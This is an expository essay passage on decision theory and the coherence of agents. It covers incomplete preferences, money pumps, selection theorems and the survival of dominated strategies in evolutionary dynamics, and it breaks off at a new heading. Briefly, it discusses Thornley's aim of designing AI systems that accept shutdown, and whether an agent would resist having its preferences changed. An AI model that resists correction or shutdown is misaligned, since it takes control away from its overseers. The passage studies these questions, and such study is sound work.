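Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B will refuse to swap B for A−.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent refuse something it strictly prefers, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from its later choices. The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required such refusals, as resoluteness does when the academic has to turn down C.

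Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is not strictly worse than X, because otherwise it would foresee a worse result and take X. Now suppose Y is strictly worse than X, so the policy forbids Y and the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it strictly prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be strictly worse than X, and the agent would have taken X instead of moving on.

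In a longer series of trades with no element of chance, the agent can plan ahead. It picks a final result it can reach, such that no other reachable result is strictly better, and heads for it. Such a result always exists if the number of results is finite and the strict preferences contain no cycles. Each choice only narrows the set of results the agent can still reach, so it never finds a strictly better one along the way.

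An agent that doesn't know what it will be offered later may pass up X and then find that everything left is worse than X, so the policy forbids every option. Thornley attributes such losses to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. This seems fair, because a utility maximizer with false beliefs about later offers can lose money too.

The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, the principle Gustafsson relies on. It allows an agent that received the album as a gift and never had the $20 to swap it for the egg, but forbids our agent to do so, even though both face the same two options. The academic could also have escaped by violating this principle, but she would have had to act against her preference for C. Our agent uses its memory only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open, and that does not seem irrational.

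### A formal choice rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a more general rule and proves that it also works under uncertainty. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. An agent that chooses by coin toss in Chang's pump is unexploitable there but not opportunistic.

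The rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent removes any plan still open to it that is strictly worse than another open plan. It also removes any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. Then it removes any remaining plan that was, at an earlier point, less choiceworthy than another remaining plan. It may follow any plan that is left.

At the second offer in Chang's pump, the first two steps rule out neither B nor A−. The agent then looks back to the start, when A was available. B was an acceptable result then and A− wasn't, so the agent keeps B. The agent looks back only to choose between plans that are already acceptable, so it never has to choose against its preferences.

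Petersen replaces full transitivity with the weaker condition that there is no cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Under this condition, an agent that re-evaluates its plans at every step will only reach results that were acceptable at the outset. The proof covers cases without uncertainty, and uncertain cases in which the agent's preferences are stable and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end doesn't need the last condition, but it does need to look back, because Petersen shows that the first two steps alone wouldn't make it opportunistic.

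The proofs for uncertain cases assume that the agent has a single probability for each event, so the gaps in its preferences come from its values rather than its beliefs. The proofs still refute the general claim about preferences, because they show that an agent can have preferences that no expected utility function describes and still avoid dominated strategies without ever acting against those preferences.

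### Several utility functions at once

Incomplete preferences can still have a precise mathematical structure. We can often describe them with a set $U$ of utility functions, where the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when all the functions agree:

$$L \succsim M \iff EU_u(L) \ge EU_u(M)\ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

For example, the egg owner's preferences might be represented by two utility functions. One assigns A, A− and B the values 70, 50 and 30, and the other assigns them 70, 50 and 100. Both rank A above A−. B ranks below A and A− on the first function but above them on the second, so she has a gap between B and each of the other two. An agent with complete preferences needs only one function.

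Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable versions of the remaining axioms, a single utility function gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery the agent strictly prefers. But this function also ranks lotteries between which the agent has a gap, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can capture the preferences exactly. They assume transitivity, independence, a continuity condition and a compact set of outcomes. Every finite set is compact.

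When the probabilities aren't given, the set that represents an agent's preferences has to include beliefs as well as values. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* starts from a theorem by Aumann and Frank Anscombe that is related to Savage's, and drops the completeness axiom. The result is a set of expected utilities in which a prize may be worth more in one state than in another, as money may be worth more to a homeowner if there is a flood. Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that every member of the set consists of one probability function and one utility function.

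These are representation theorems too, so they don't imply that agents with gaps in their preferences do well. They also don't determine what an agent does when its utility functions disagree. For that, the agent needs a further rule such as Petersen's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest using utilities with several components to model people whose values don't reduce to one scale. Like Thornley and Petersen, they argue that a rational agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility.

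### Apples and oranges

Suppose a consumer whose preferences are represented by a set of utility functions likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging them. Write $(4,-2)$ for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She has a preferential gap between this trade and her present holdings, $(0,0)$, and another between $(-2,4)$ and $(0,0)$.

Someone offers her a coin toss between the two trades. On average, she will gain one apple and one orange. If every function in her set gives each fruit a constant positive value, every function ranks the toss above $(0,0)$, so she strictly prefers the toss. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has now.

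Lederman proposes Negative Dominance, a principle that rules this out. If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle, because if no outcome of the first lottery is strictly preferred to any outcome of the second, completeness implies that every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first.

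He proves that an agent with gaps like the consumer's can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence, if it is neutral towards risk whenever only one fruit is at stake. This neutrality means that a fair coin toss between gaining two apples and losing two apples is exactly as good as $(0,0)$. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a lottery with equal chances of $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. It is a mixture of a toss over apples and a toss over oranges, each as good as $(0,0)$, so by independence the whole lottery is as good as $(0,0)$.
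2. Replace $(-2,0)$ with $(-2,2)$, and $(0,-2)$ with $(2,-2)$. Each change adds two pieces of one fruit and takes nothing away, so by independence the new lottery is strictly better than $(0,0)$.
3. Half of the new lottery is a toss between $(0,2)$ and $(-2,2)$. Only the apples vary, so this is as good as $(-1,2)$. In the same way, the other half is as good as $(2,-1)$.
4. So she strictly prefers an even chance of $(-1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. But she prefers neither of these trades to $(0,0)$, which violates Negative Dominance.

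The consumer may have views about some exchange rates, as long as she still has preferential gaps for suitable trades in both directions. Lederman responds by giving up independence. He shows that an agent can consistently satisfy Negative Dominance and also value a lottery at its average whenever the agent can compare all the lottery's outcomes with one another. He hasn't found a simple utility formula for such an agent.

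This is a difficulty for the view that preferences with gaps can be perfectly rational, but much less of one for the view that agents with gaps can avoid exploitation. If the consumer accepts the toss and gets four apples for two oranges, she hasn't ended up with anything worse than what she had. Petersen's results for uncertain cases assume an agent who values plans by their expected utility under each function in a set, so they apply to a consumer who accepts the toss. Someone who gives up independence would need a separate proof.

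Refusing every trade that she doesn't strictly prefer isn't safe either. If the two trades are available one after the other and she refuses both, she misses the certain gain of two apples and two oranges that she would get by accepting both.

### A committee that signs a contract

The consumer behaves a little like a committee in which one member cares mostly about apples, another mostly about oranges, and each has a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that we can view any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximizers. One of his examples was a market, which outsiders may be unable to exploit even though it doesn't maximize any utility function of its own.

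He changed his mind four years later. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee does follow a dominated strategy, because its members could all gain by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences. The dispute mattered to them because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that accept being shut down.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

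| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be left with mushroom.

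Before trading starts, they can agree to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities. Raising John's probability makes anchovy more likely and raising David's makes it less likely, so they can choose probabilities for which the two effects cancel out. Suppose the contract moves 5 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 5 from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays the same, while pepperoni becomes 5 points more likely and mushroom 5 points less likely, so both men are better off.

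Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent that prefers some option A to another option B but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. They argue that such an agent can improve its prospects by adding preferences at random. They also show that if no three options are related in this way, one can sort the options into groups of ties and number the groups in order of preference, which gives a utility function. They conclude that only an agent with a utility function has no incentive to change its preferences.

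They present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several weak points. For example, it assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which pizzas they will be offered, and that their bargaining doesn't break down. It also assumes that the two men think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

### Foresight instead of a contract

Thornley's reply, in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, focuses on this lack of foresight. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. They would make at least the first swap, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Once they have anchovy, they may keep it or swap it for pepperoni. Thornley calls this policy the Caprice Rule. An agent following it rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good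 on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may then choose any remaining sequence, even at random.

In this case, the rule alone keeps the committee from ending up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, which was the purpose of the contract. The committee's preferences also remain incomplete, so it may choose either anchovy or pepperoni when no further trades will follow.

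An agent without foresight doesn't know that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Somebody else with foresight might have one, such as a designer who sets the agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer might do well to complete them, but he argues that this depends on which trades are likely.

Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B, and picks A with probability $p$. Half the time, picking B would lead to an offer of A+, a slightly better version of A. The other half of the time, picking A would lead to an offer of B+. The probability that the agent follows a dominated strategy is

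$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is, so the designer gains nothing by making it always pick A or always pick B. If the first case has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, an agent that always picks B reduces this probability to 0.4. But an agent with foresight reduces it to zero.

These replies show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences. Thornley acknowledges that they don't show it will resist completing them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason not to let anyone reverse this preference, since it would then choose Y. If it instead has a gap between X and Y, and someone gives it a preference for X, it will start choosing X, which it already had no objection to. So it may have no reason to protect its gaps.

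### Behaving as if the gaps were closed

An agent that plans ahead also has to be consistent in how it chooses between options that its preferences don't rank. Suppose John and David toss a coin. On heads they will choose between mushroom and anchovy, and on tails between anchovy and pepperoni. They could plan to take mushroom on heads and anchovy on tails, and neither choice would be objectionable by itself. But this plan gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5, while taking anchovy on heads and pepperoni on tails gives David 2.5 and John 2, so the first plan is dominated.

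This example is a case of Pearce's theorem about acts and priors, with utility functions in place of states of the world. Suppose the agent has finitely many utility functions and finitely many plans, and can randomize between the plans. If no plan or mixture of plans does better than the agent's plan on every function, then the agent's plan has the highest expected value under some weighted average of the functions. Since this average is itself a utility function, an agent that adopts one undominated plan for everything it might face will act from then on as an expected utility maximizer would.

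Wentworth raised a similar objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understood Petersen's rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. He thought that a machine's actual behavior matters for its willingness to shut down, and that the other plans it could acceptably have chosen hardly matter.

Petersen replies that we should distinguish between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent does. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted it to choose the water.

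The difference shows up if we offer the agent other choices. Suppose it has a gap between any version of A and any version of B. We offer it A, A+ and B, and it takes B. If we infer that it prefers B to A+, we may predict its next choice wrongly, because it might take A+. If we infer that it is indifferent between A+ and B, we have to predict that it will take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, but it might take A+. We predict its behaviour correctly only if we allow for the gap.

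Petersen also considers agents that face trades they had not thought of. If these trades lead only to results that were already available, the agent's options don't narrow. If the trades bring new results, its options may narrow, but it can still choose freely among some results that it can't compare. Suppose it can compare cars with cars and holidays with holidays, but not cars with holidays. It will always choose the best car or the best holiday available, but it won't have to start preferring cars to holidays.

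An agent can behave as if its preferences were complete without having complete preferences. Two identical agents could adopt plans that correspond to different weighted averages, and one agent could use different averages in two situations that it hadn't foreseen together. But if an agent makes a single plan for its whole life, Wentworth is right that the gaps in its preferences will have little effect on its later observed behavior.

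The gaps also give the agent less reason to keep what it has than one might expect. A reader pointed out to Petersen that if an agent holding A can swap it for B, and then B for A+, it misses a sure gain by refusing the first swap. Petersen's rule lets the agent keep B or go on to A+, but not stay with A. An agent can therefore make an effort to swap A for B even though it has no preference between them.

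### An undominated strategy that maximizes nothing

The result about weighted averages requires a finite number of plans. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample to the conjecture that any *strategy* that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated, and the player in that counterexample has no gaps in its preferences.

The counterexample involves a hidden whole number. You can refuse to play, in which case nothing happens, or you can pick a number. You lose if you pick the hidden number and win otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number you pick could be the hidden one.

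But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior. Let $a$ be how much better winning is than refusing, and $b$ how much worse losing is. If you give the number $k$ a probability $p_k$ of being the hidden one, then picking $k$ is better than refusing if

$$(1-p_k)\,a - p_k\,b > 0.$$

Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, you only need a number with a probability below about one in a million. There must be one, because the probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1.

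The essay presents this as a game with an unlimited number of turns, in which the player counts up to the chosen number. It leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns, and suggests that Wald's theorem covers games with only one. But if the player can name a number directly, the counterexample needs only one turn, so the number of options has to be limited too. This doesn't matter much in practice, because no real agent has infinitely many options.

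One reader objected that someone who turns down every good bet merely because they might lose is doing something wrong, even if the strategy isn't dominated. The same problem arises for agents with gaps in their preferences. Another reader imagined a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and refuses them because she has adopted Thornley's policy. Her strategy isn't dominated if she can't compare being single with being married to any of them.

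Many agents besides expected utility maximizers therefore avoid dominated strategies. Some have a few gaps in their preferences and plan well, and most of their behaviour may look much like a maximizer's. Others avoid dominated strategies only because they have so many gaps. An agent that couldn't compare any two final results could do anything without following a dominated strategy.

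## From a dominated strategy to an agent that does not survive

The academic who paid the dean $60 followed a dominated strategy, but the proof of this doesn't involve any process, such as evolution or a market, that creates or removes agents.

*Selection Theorems* proposes a research programme to fill this gap. Wentworth wants theorems about the "type signature" of the agents that such processes favour. In programming, a type signature describes the kinds of data a function takes in and returns. An agent's type signature has three parts: representation (what its main components are), interfaces (what those components take in and pass on), and embedding (how they relate to the physical system or program that implements the agent).

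In a result like Wald's, the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. The embedding is almost empty, because the theorem shows only that the agent behaves as if it had these components. Wentworth also suggests starting from observed cases. For example, animals that stay in one place usually don't develop brains, and he asks whether this could be turned into a general theorem. His examples of existing selection theorems include the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to bet, and results about the models inside systems that control their surroundings.

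He acknowledges that a theorem in his programme "need not directly talk about selection". It can describe a property of the best agents, of most of the best agents, or of "broad" optima, which are large regions of similar designs that all do well.

A review published with the essay hopes that selection theorems will do for AI safety what complexity theory does for algorithms. Any program that sorts five items by comparing pairs needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 cases and there are 120 possible orders. This holds however the program works. But it also holds for every such program, including terrible ones, so we can apply it without knowing how anyone came to write the program. A theorem about dominated strategies only sorts strategies into better and worse. To conclude that few survivors will follow the worse ones, we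 need several more premises:

- What the agent loses by its own standards also counts as a loss by the selection criterion.
- The situations in which it loses come up while selection is going on.
- The process can reach a variant that avoids the loss.
- The advantage of that variant exceeds both the noise in the process and the cost of being consistent.
- The conclusion covers most survivors and not just the best possible agent.
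- The survivors keep the feature in situations that the process never presented.

### What the agent loses and what the selector counts

Suppose a developer is choosing between coding assistants and keeps the ones whose code passes the most tests. One assistant has circular preferences about indentation: it prefers tabs to two spaces, two spaces to four, and four spaces to tabs. Each time it changes the indentation, it must add a comment recording the change, and it dislikes comments. After three changes it has the indentation it started with and three comments it didn't want, so its strategy is dominated by making no changes. But comments don't affect test results, so if the changes take no noticeable time, the developer has no reason to prefer an assistant without circular preferences.

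Another assistant cares only about putting as many blank lines as possible in its output. Its preferences satisfy every axiom, and nobody could lead it through a series of trades that leaves it with fewer blank lines. The developer still deletes it, because it produces no code that runs.

A milder conflict can also give the developer a reason to change a consistent agent. Grace imagines an AI system that values red balls more on Tuesdays. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better, even though both have consistent preferences. The owner will want to correct the system, but only because its preferences differ from hers.

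An agent's inconsistency is therefore most likely to affect whether it is selected when the inconsistency wastes something the selector measures, or something the agent needs to score well, such as money, energy or time.

### Small losses and rare traps

Suppose this premise holds and an inconsistent type leaves 1% fewer offspring per generation than a consistent type. The ratio of inconsistent to consistent agents is multiplied by 0.99 every generation. It halves in

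$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69 \text{ generations,}$$

and falls to a thousandth of its original value in about 690. That is slow for elephants but fast for bacteria, and it is enough to remove the type eventually if nothing brings it back.

Mutation can bring it back. Let $s$ be the loss per generation, $\mu$ the fraction of the consistent type's offspring that mutate into the inconsistent type, and $q$ the inconsistent type's share of the population. After one generation, the consistent type's share is

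$$(1-q)\,\frac{1-\mu}{1-sq}.$$

This equals its old share, $1-q$, when $sq = \mu$. If $s$ is 1% and $\mu$ is 0.1%, the inconsistent type therefore settles at 10% of the population. (If mutation also runs in the other direction at the same rate, it settles at about 9%.)

Suppose the trap that causes the 1% loss arises only once in 1,000 generations. The average loss per generation is then 0.001%, a hundredth of the mutation rate, so mutation affects the population much more than selection does. If mutation only turns the consistent type into the other type, the consistent type slowly disappears, although it is never worse off. If mutation is equally frequent in both directions, each type ends up with very nearly half of the population.

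Averaging is misleading if the trap is deadly. Even a rare trap can remove a type if it kills every inconsistent agent at once, because the type then disappears the first time this happens and returns only if mutation produces it again. The academic's $60 loss is too small to have this effect unless someone exploits the academic repeatedly.

Consistency may also reduce an agent's number of offspring. Suppose the consistent type has 2% fewer offspring because the brain tissue it needs to check its preferences for circles uses energy. It then does about 1% worse than the type that skips the check and falls into the trap, so selection removes the consistent type instead, at about the same speed as before.

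Noise matters most when the selector tests each candidate only briefly. Suppose a developer is choosing between two coding assistants, one that would pass 80% of all possible tests and one that would pass 80.8%. If the developer runs 100 random tests on each, the better assistant scores higher only about 56% of the time. With 10,000 tests each, it scores higher about 92% of the time.

### Better variants and new situations

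Selection can favour only agents that already exist. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, point out that in models of pure selection without mutation, a strategy that is absent at the start never appears. Mutation or redesign has to supply the better variant, and small changes may not be enough. The assistant that cycles through indentation layouts could stop by keeping a record of its earlier edits and refusing to return to a layout it has already rejected. Neither change helps without the other, and the record uses memory, so a process that keeps only immediate improvements would probably not find the combination.

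Even if the better variant appears, a theorem about the best agent may be a poor guide to the agents we get. In the example with 0.1% mutation, the best agents are all consistent, but a tenth of the population isn't. Similarly, if a million different programs pass all of a developer's tests, a search that stops at the first success will almost certainly not return the fastest one. It therefore matters whether a theorem covers a single optimum or, as Wentworth also allows, a broad one.

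A trader with circular preferences could survive in a town full of dishonest dealers by refusing to trade with strangers. Selection in that town would favour her caution without making her preferences any less circular. If she moved elsewhere and a trusted colleague proposed the same three exchanges, she might accept them all. Selection acts on what agents do in the situations they meet, and many different sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour in those situations. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would be an exception, because they would look for their vulnerabilities in advance.

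### When evolution removes dominated strategies

Evolutionary game theorists have studied a version of this problem in which the agent's preferences can't differ from the selection criterion. They model a large population in which each agent plays one of several strategies. Write $x_i$ for the share of the population that plays strategy $i$, and $F_i(x)$ for its payoff, which may depend on what the other agents play. Payoff is defined as whatever the selection process responds to. A strategy $i$ is *strictly dominated* by $j$ if $F_i(x) < F_j(x)$ for every possible state $x$ of the population. This condition is stronger than the one we have used so far, because the strategy has to do worse in every state.

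The best-known model is the replicator dynamic, in which each strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the population's average payoff $\bar F$:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,\bigl(F_i(x) - \bar F(x)\bigr).$$

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that if every strategy is present at the start, this dynamic eliminates any strategy that another one strictly dominates. The proof is short. The average payoff cancels when we compare two strategies, so

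$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right) = \frac{x_i}{x_j}\,\bigl(F_i(x) - F_j(x)\bigr).$$

If $j$ strictly dominates $i$ and payoffs vary continuously, the difference in brackets is always below some negative number $-c$. The ratio then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$, and $x_i$ goes to zero. With $c = 0.01$, this decay is the continuous version of the halving every 69 generations. The same argument works for any process in which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher percentage growth rates. Viossat (2011) surveys and unifies the many results of this kind.

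A strategy can also be worse than a mixture of others without being worse than any one of them. Playing safe for a payoff of 4 was an example, because the two bets each paid 10 in one state and 0 in the other, so an even mixture of them averaged 5. The replicator dynamic removes safe players too, whichever states occur. The logarithm of their share falls at a rate of $5 - 4 = 1$ relative to the average of the logarithms of the two bets' shares.

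But suppose a strategy's growth rate depends on the square root of its payoff, perhaps because each extra unit of food adds less to an animal's fertility. Safe players now grow at a rate of 2 (before we subtract the population's average rate). If each state occurs half of the time, each kind of bettor averages $\sqrt{10}/2 \approx 1.58$, so the safe players take over. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) gives the general condition for avoiding this, called convex monotonicity. Roughly, a strategy must grow more slowly than any mixture that earns more than it does, where a mixture's growth rate is the weighted average of the rates of the strategies in it. Processes that meet this condition eliminate all strictly dominated strategies. If growth rates depend on current payoffs in a way that violates the condition, some of these strategies survive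 in some games.

### When dominated strategies survive

One might hope that at least the simplest case is safe, in which a single strategy is better than another all the time. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that it isn't. They assume four things about how the population changes:

- *Continuity.* Small changes in payoffs or in the population lead only to small changes in its direction and speed.
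- *Positive correlation.* Whenever the population is changing, growth rates correlate positively with payoffs.
- *Nash stationarity.* The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by switching.
- *Innovation.* If the population isn't at an equilibrium and an unused strategy is among the best available, some agents start to use it.

For every process that satisfies these conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps at least some fixed share of the population forever, from most starting points.

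They begin with simpler cases that show how this happens. One is rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 1 for winning, −2 for losing and 0 for a draw. Because losses are larger than wins, the population keeps cycling from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back under the processes they consider here. They then add a fourth strategy, "twin", which does exactly what scissors does but always earns $d$ less, so scissors strictly dominates it.

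In what economists call the Smith dynamic, agents occasionally pick a strategy at random from the list and switch to it with a probability proportional to how much more it currently earns than their own. When most agents play paper, scissors and twin both earn much more than paper, and agents try twin as often as scissors even if hardly anybody is using twin. Twin players switch to scissors only slowly, because they gain just $d$ by switching. Before they have all switched, the population shifts to other strategies, and when paper later becomes common again, more paper players switch to twin.

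In the simulations, twin kept returning to at least 10% of the population for values of $d$ up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for values up to 0.66. These are large handicaps in a game where a win is worth 1. When agents compared a strategy with the population's average payoff instead of their own, twin returned to 10% only for values of $d$ up to 0.14.

The replicator dynamic avoids the theorem because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays, which violates two of the conditions, innovation and Nash stationarity. But adding a little of another dynamic can undo this. Hofbauer and Sandholm tried a process that was nine tenths replicator and one tenth Smith, in a milder game where the payoff for losing is −1.1, and the dominated twin survived. A population whose members always switch to the best strategy also eliminates dominated ones, but it violates continuity, since a tiny change in payoffs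 can change which strategy everyone switches to.

Twin survives because the process increases its share of the population when its current payoff is good, and never reduces that share enough when it is second best. Mutation kept 10% alive in the earlier calculation, but it can't be the cause here, because positive correlation rules out random mutation that pushes the population towards strategies regardless of their payoffs.

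Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that copying other agents can have the same effect. In the standard models, an agent who is thinking of switching meets one other agent at random, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. Suppose instead that the agent meets three others, lists the different strategies they use, and picks one from the list at random. If two use A and one uses B, the agent is as likely to consider B as A, which gives rare strategies an advantage.

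We can calculate the size of this effect when there are only two strategies and agents adopt the one they picked with a probability proportional to its payoff. A very rare strategy gets picked about 1.5 times as often as its share would suggest. A strategy that always earns 10% less than the other still settles at about 39% of the population. One that earns 20% less settles at about 27%, and a strategy disappears only if its payoff is at least a third lower. Agents who follow this rule may switch to a strategy that earns less than their current one, but Mertikopoulos and Viossat also prove that dominated strategies can survive when agents compare payoffs before switching, as long as the process favours rare or frequent strategies and the game keeps the population's mix of strategies changing.

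That last requirement limits all the results for agents who respond sensibly to payoffs. Once play settles down, payoffs stop changing, and even simple rules remove strategies that are not the best available. A developer who scores programs on a fixed set of tasks is close to this case. Traders whose profits depend on other traders, or programs that train against each other, may not be. An environment that changes for outside reasons can also keep a population's strategies changing. The theorems prove that suitable games exist, but not how common they are. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that an agent who recognised a strategy as dominated would avoid it, but they argue that in large, complicated games, agents often can't make all the comparisons needed to recognise one.

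### A force towards coherence

Grace argues that there is a "force" pushing advanced AI toward coherence, though she doesn't claim that selection or anything else will make it perfectly coherent. The force can act in three ways. The agent may have a reason to reform itself, its makers may have a reason to make it more coherent (or a selection procedure may do so), or coherent agents may have an advantage in competition. She works out the case of self-reform and expects the others to be similar.

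Part of her argument answers the objection that every behavior maximizes some utility function. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are happily spending time together. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither partner will let the other drive. Both cars are stationary, but an observer should expect the second to leave once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, an observer could find a utility function that fits almost any sequence of purchases by an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. If the assistant actually wants a good membership and a low price, but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

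Grace thinks this kind of change would usually make the agent more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. She also compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. Each undoes some of the others' work, so the company gets less done in any direction than it would under one of them.

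The company is a better example than the balls. An agent with no fixed price between ten and fifteen may have a preferential gap, and as we have seen, such an agent can avoid dominated strategies by remembering what it turned down. It faces pressure to settle on a price only if it chooses carelessly, for example by buying at fifteen and selling at ten.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah said that he had been arguing against a different step. He accepted that an agent that already cares about some things may have reason to pursue them more consistently, but he doubted that intelligence alone implies caring about anything. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things, and he could imagine very intelligent expert systems that didn't. Grace agreed that the force probably doesn't act on systems with no goals. She wasn't sure whether it becomes strong as soon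 as a system has weak goals, or only when the system is already close to a maximizer.

Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. He compared utility to the "health points" in computer games, where a character loses points when hurt and dies when they reach zero. Health points are obviously related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but those theorems don't help anyone design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, if it worked in practice, but thought that people were using utility to reason about how minds work inside, which is more like designing the liver.

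This objection makes it hard to specify the end point of Grace's force. It matters less for the claim that wasteful conflicts tend to disappear, because we can count the company's abandoned projects without knowing what a fully coherent company would be like.

### The cost of consistency

The philosopher Adam Bales, in a paper listed on PhilPeople, argues against the stronger claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether and so act as if it were maximizing expected utility. He accepts that people will work hard to make AI systems capable, and that this will probably make the systems less exploitable. But he doubts that they will become completely unexploitable, because he thinks the benefits of this are smaller, and the drawbacks larger, than they seem.

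On the benefits, he points out that a money pump does no harm unless someone operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the trades. An agent whose cyclic preferences include a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none. Consistency also doesn't protect an agent against most of the ways people actually exploit each other. A fraudster can lie to a perfect maximizer, a better-informed investor can profit from trading with it, and a government can threaten it.

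Removing inconsistencies takes effort that the agent could spend on something else, such as understanding financial markets better, which might save it more money. Exact maximization can also require too much computation. If the agent describes the world with thirty yes-or-no facts, it has about a billion possible states to average over, and each further fact doubles the number. The agent can group similar states or use approximations, but it then loses detail or accuracy.

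Another drawback arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the system has the academic's circular preferences and gives its successor consistent ones by making it prefer A to C. The successor may then pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. This is a problem for the idea that agents will reform themselves, although the system might still accept this outcome if it expected the dean to call every day.

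Bales also suggests that greater intelligence might make exploitation more likely. People violate the axioms in many ways, while studies have found that many other animals satisfy them at least approximately. A more intelligent agent distinguishes more options, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent. There are 45 pairs to compare among ten options and 499,500 among a thousand. This seems to explain why perfect consistency is difficult. But the comparison with animals is weak evidence about selection, because experimenters can offer an animal only a few simple choices, and the people who violate the axioms are still much better than animals at getting most of what they want.

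The points about exploiters are Bales's strongest reply to arguments from money pumps, but they don't apply to all of the waste that Grace describes. The company's executives can undo each other's work, and the robot can polish and unpolish the same floor, without anyone exploiting them. Such losses happen every day and a developer can see them, so they meet most of the premises for selection. They may also be easy to remove, because a developer can stop a robot from repeatedly polishing and unpolishing a floor without making all of its preferences consistent.

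As evidence that the force has limits, Grace notes that humans still make choices like those of the gambler who violated independence, even after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to machines, since well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. The strength of the force depends on how easily an agent or its makers can change its preferences, and a program may be much easier to change than a brain.

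So she and Bales disagree less than their conclusions suggest. She says that there is some pressure towards coherence, and he says that it is too weak to make agents fully coherent. Both will be right if agents and developers remove an inconsistency whenever doing so is worth the effort. They will then remove the circular preferences that waste a lot of money or time every day and leave those that rarely matter. Bales finds a similar claim more plausible, that AI systems come closer to maximizing expected utility in situations they meet often, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. Such a system could look coherent throughout its testing and still have circular preferences about options that nobody thought to offer it.

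## What evolution and markets select

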